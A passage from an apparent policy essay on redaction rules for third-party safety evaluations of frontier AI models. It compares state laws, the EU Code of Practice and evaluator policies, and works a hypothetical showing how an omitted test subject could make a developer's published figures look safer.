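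Mandatory audits would reduce that dependence. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of ...". The developer chooses and hires the auditor, who checks whether it obeyed the law. A developer could pass while publishing reports that tell readers very little, if the law allowed the omissions.

California passed another law, SB 813, in September 2026. The state will officially recognise qualified evaluators, but developers don't have to use them. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to have a licensed organisation assess them every six months.

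| Arrangement | Who makes the cuts | Accepted grounds | What readers learn about a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI | Any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms | Whether METR thought it important to the conclusions |
| SecureBio's policy | SecureBio, after the developer identifies confidential information | Danger; protected intellectual property | Whether it materially affects the conclusions |
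| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | The developer, while the evaluator keeps editorial control | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Whether it is material to the conclusions |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Trade secrets; cybersecurity; public safety; national security; other laws | What kind of cut it is and why, as far as the reason allows |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Effectiveness of safeguards; sensitive commercial information | The Code requires no explanation |

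### One redaction under two sets of rules

Suppose the developer of a chatbot called Q hires an evaluator to test Q's successor before release. The evaluator asks 20 dangerous questions on each of four subjects. The model gives real help with 2, 3 and 1 of the questions on the first three subjects, and with 14 on the fourth. The developer asks the evaluator to delete everything about the fourth subject from the report, because naming it would show attackers where the model is weakest.

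This attention hazard is a good reason for the cut, but the cut makes the model look much safer than it is. The model gave helpful answers to 6 of the 60 remaining questions (10%), compared with 20 of the full 80 (25%).

Under SecureBio's policy, the evaluator decides whether the subject's name is dangerous, after taking advice if necessary. If it agrees with the developer that the name is dangerous, it has to hide the name without hiding the result. It should probably leave all four subjects unnamed, because a reader who knows three of them may be able to guess the fourth. It can still publish the 25% and add that one subject accounted for 14 of the 20 failures. If it decides that even this is too dangerous, it has to tell readers that a redaction changed the conclusion.

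SB 53 applies to the report the developer has to publish, not to the evaluator's report. The developer could probably justify leaving out the subject's name as necessary for public safety. It would struggle to justify leaving out the 25%, because that figure doesn't identify the subject. Yet it might publish the 10% and add that it had removed the results on one subject because they could help attackers. That explanation would be true, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to add that the missing subject was the worst one.

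The attorney general might argue that the 10% was materially misleading, but would first have to learn about the 14 answers, which would be recorded in the developer's files and known to an evaluator who may have signed an NDA. If the evaluator keeps the right to publish its own report, as SecureBio does, anyone can compare the 25% with the developer's 10% and ask why they differ.
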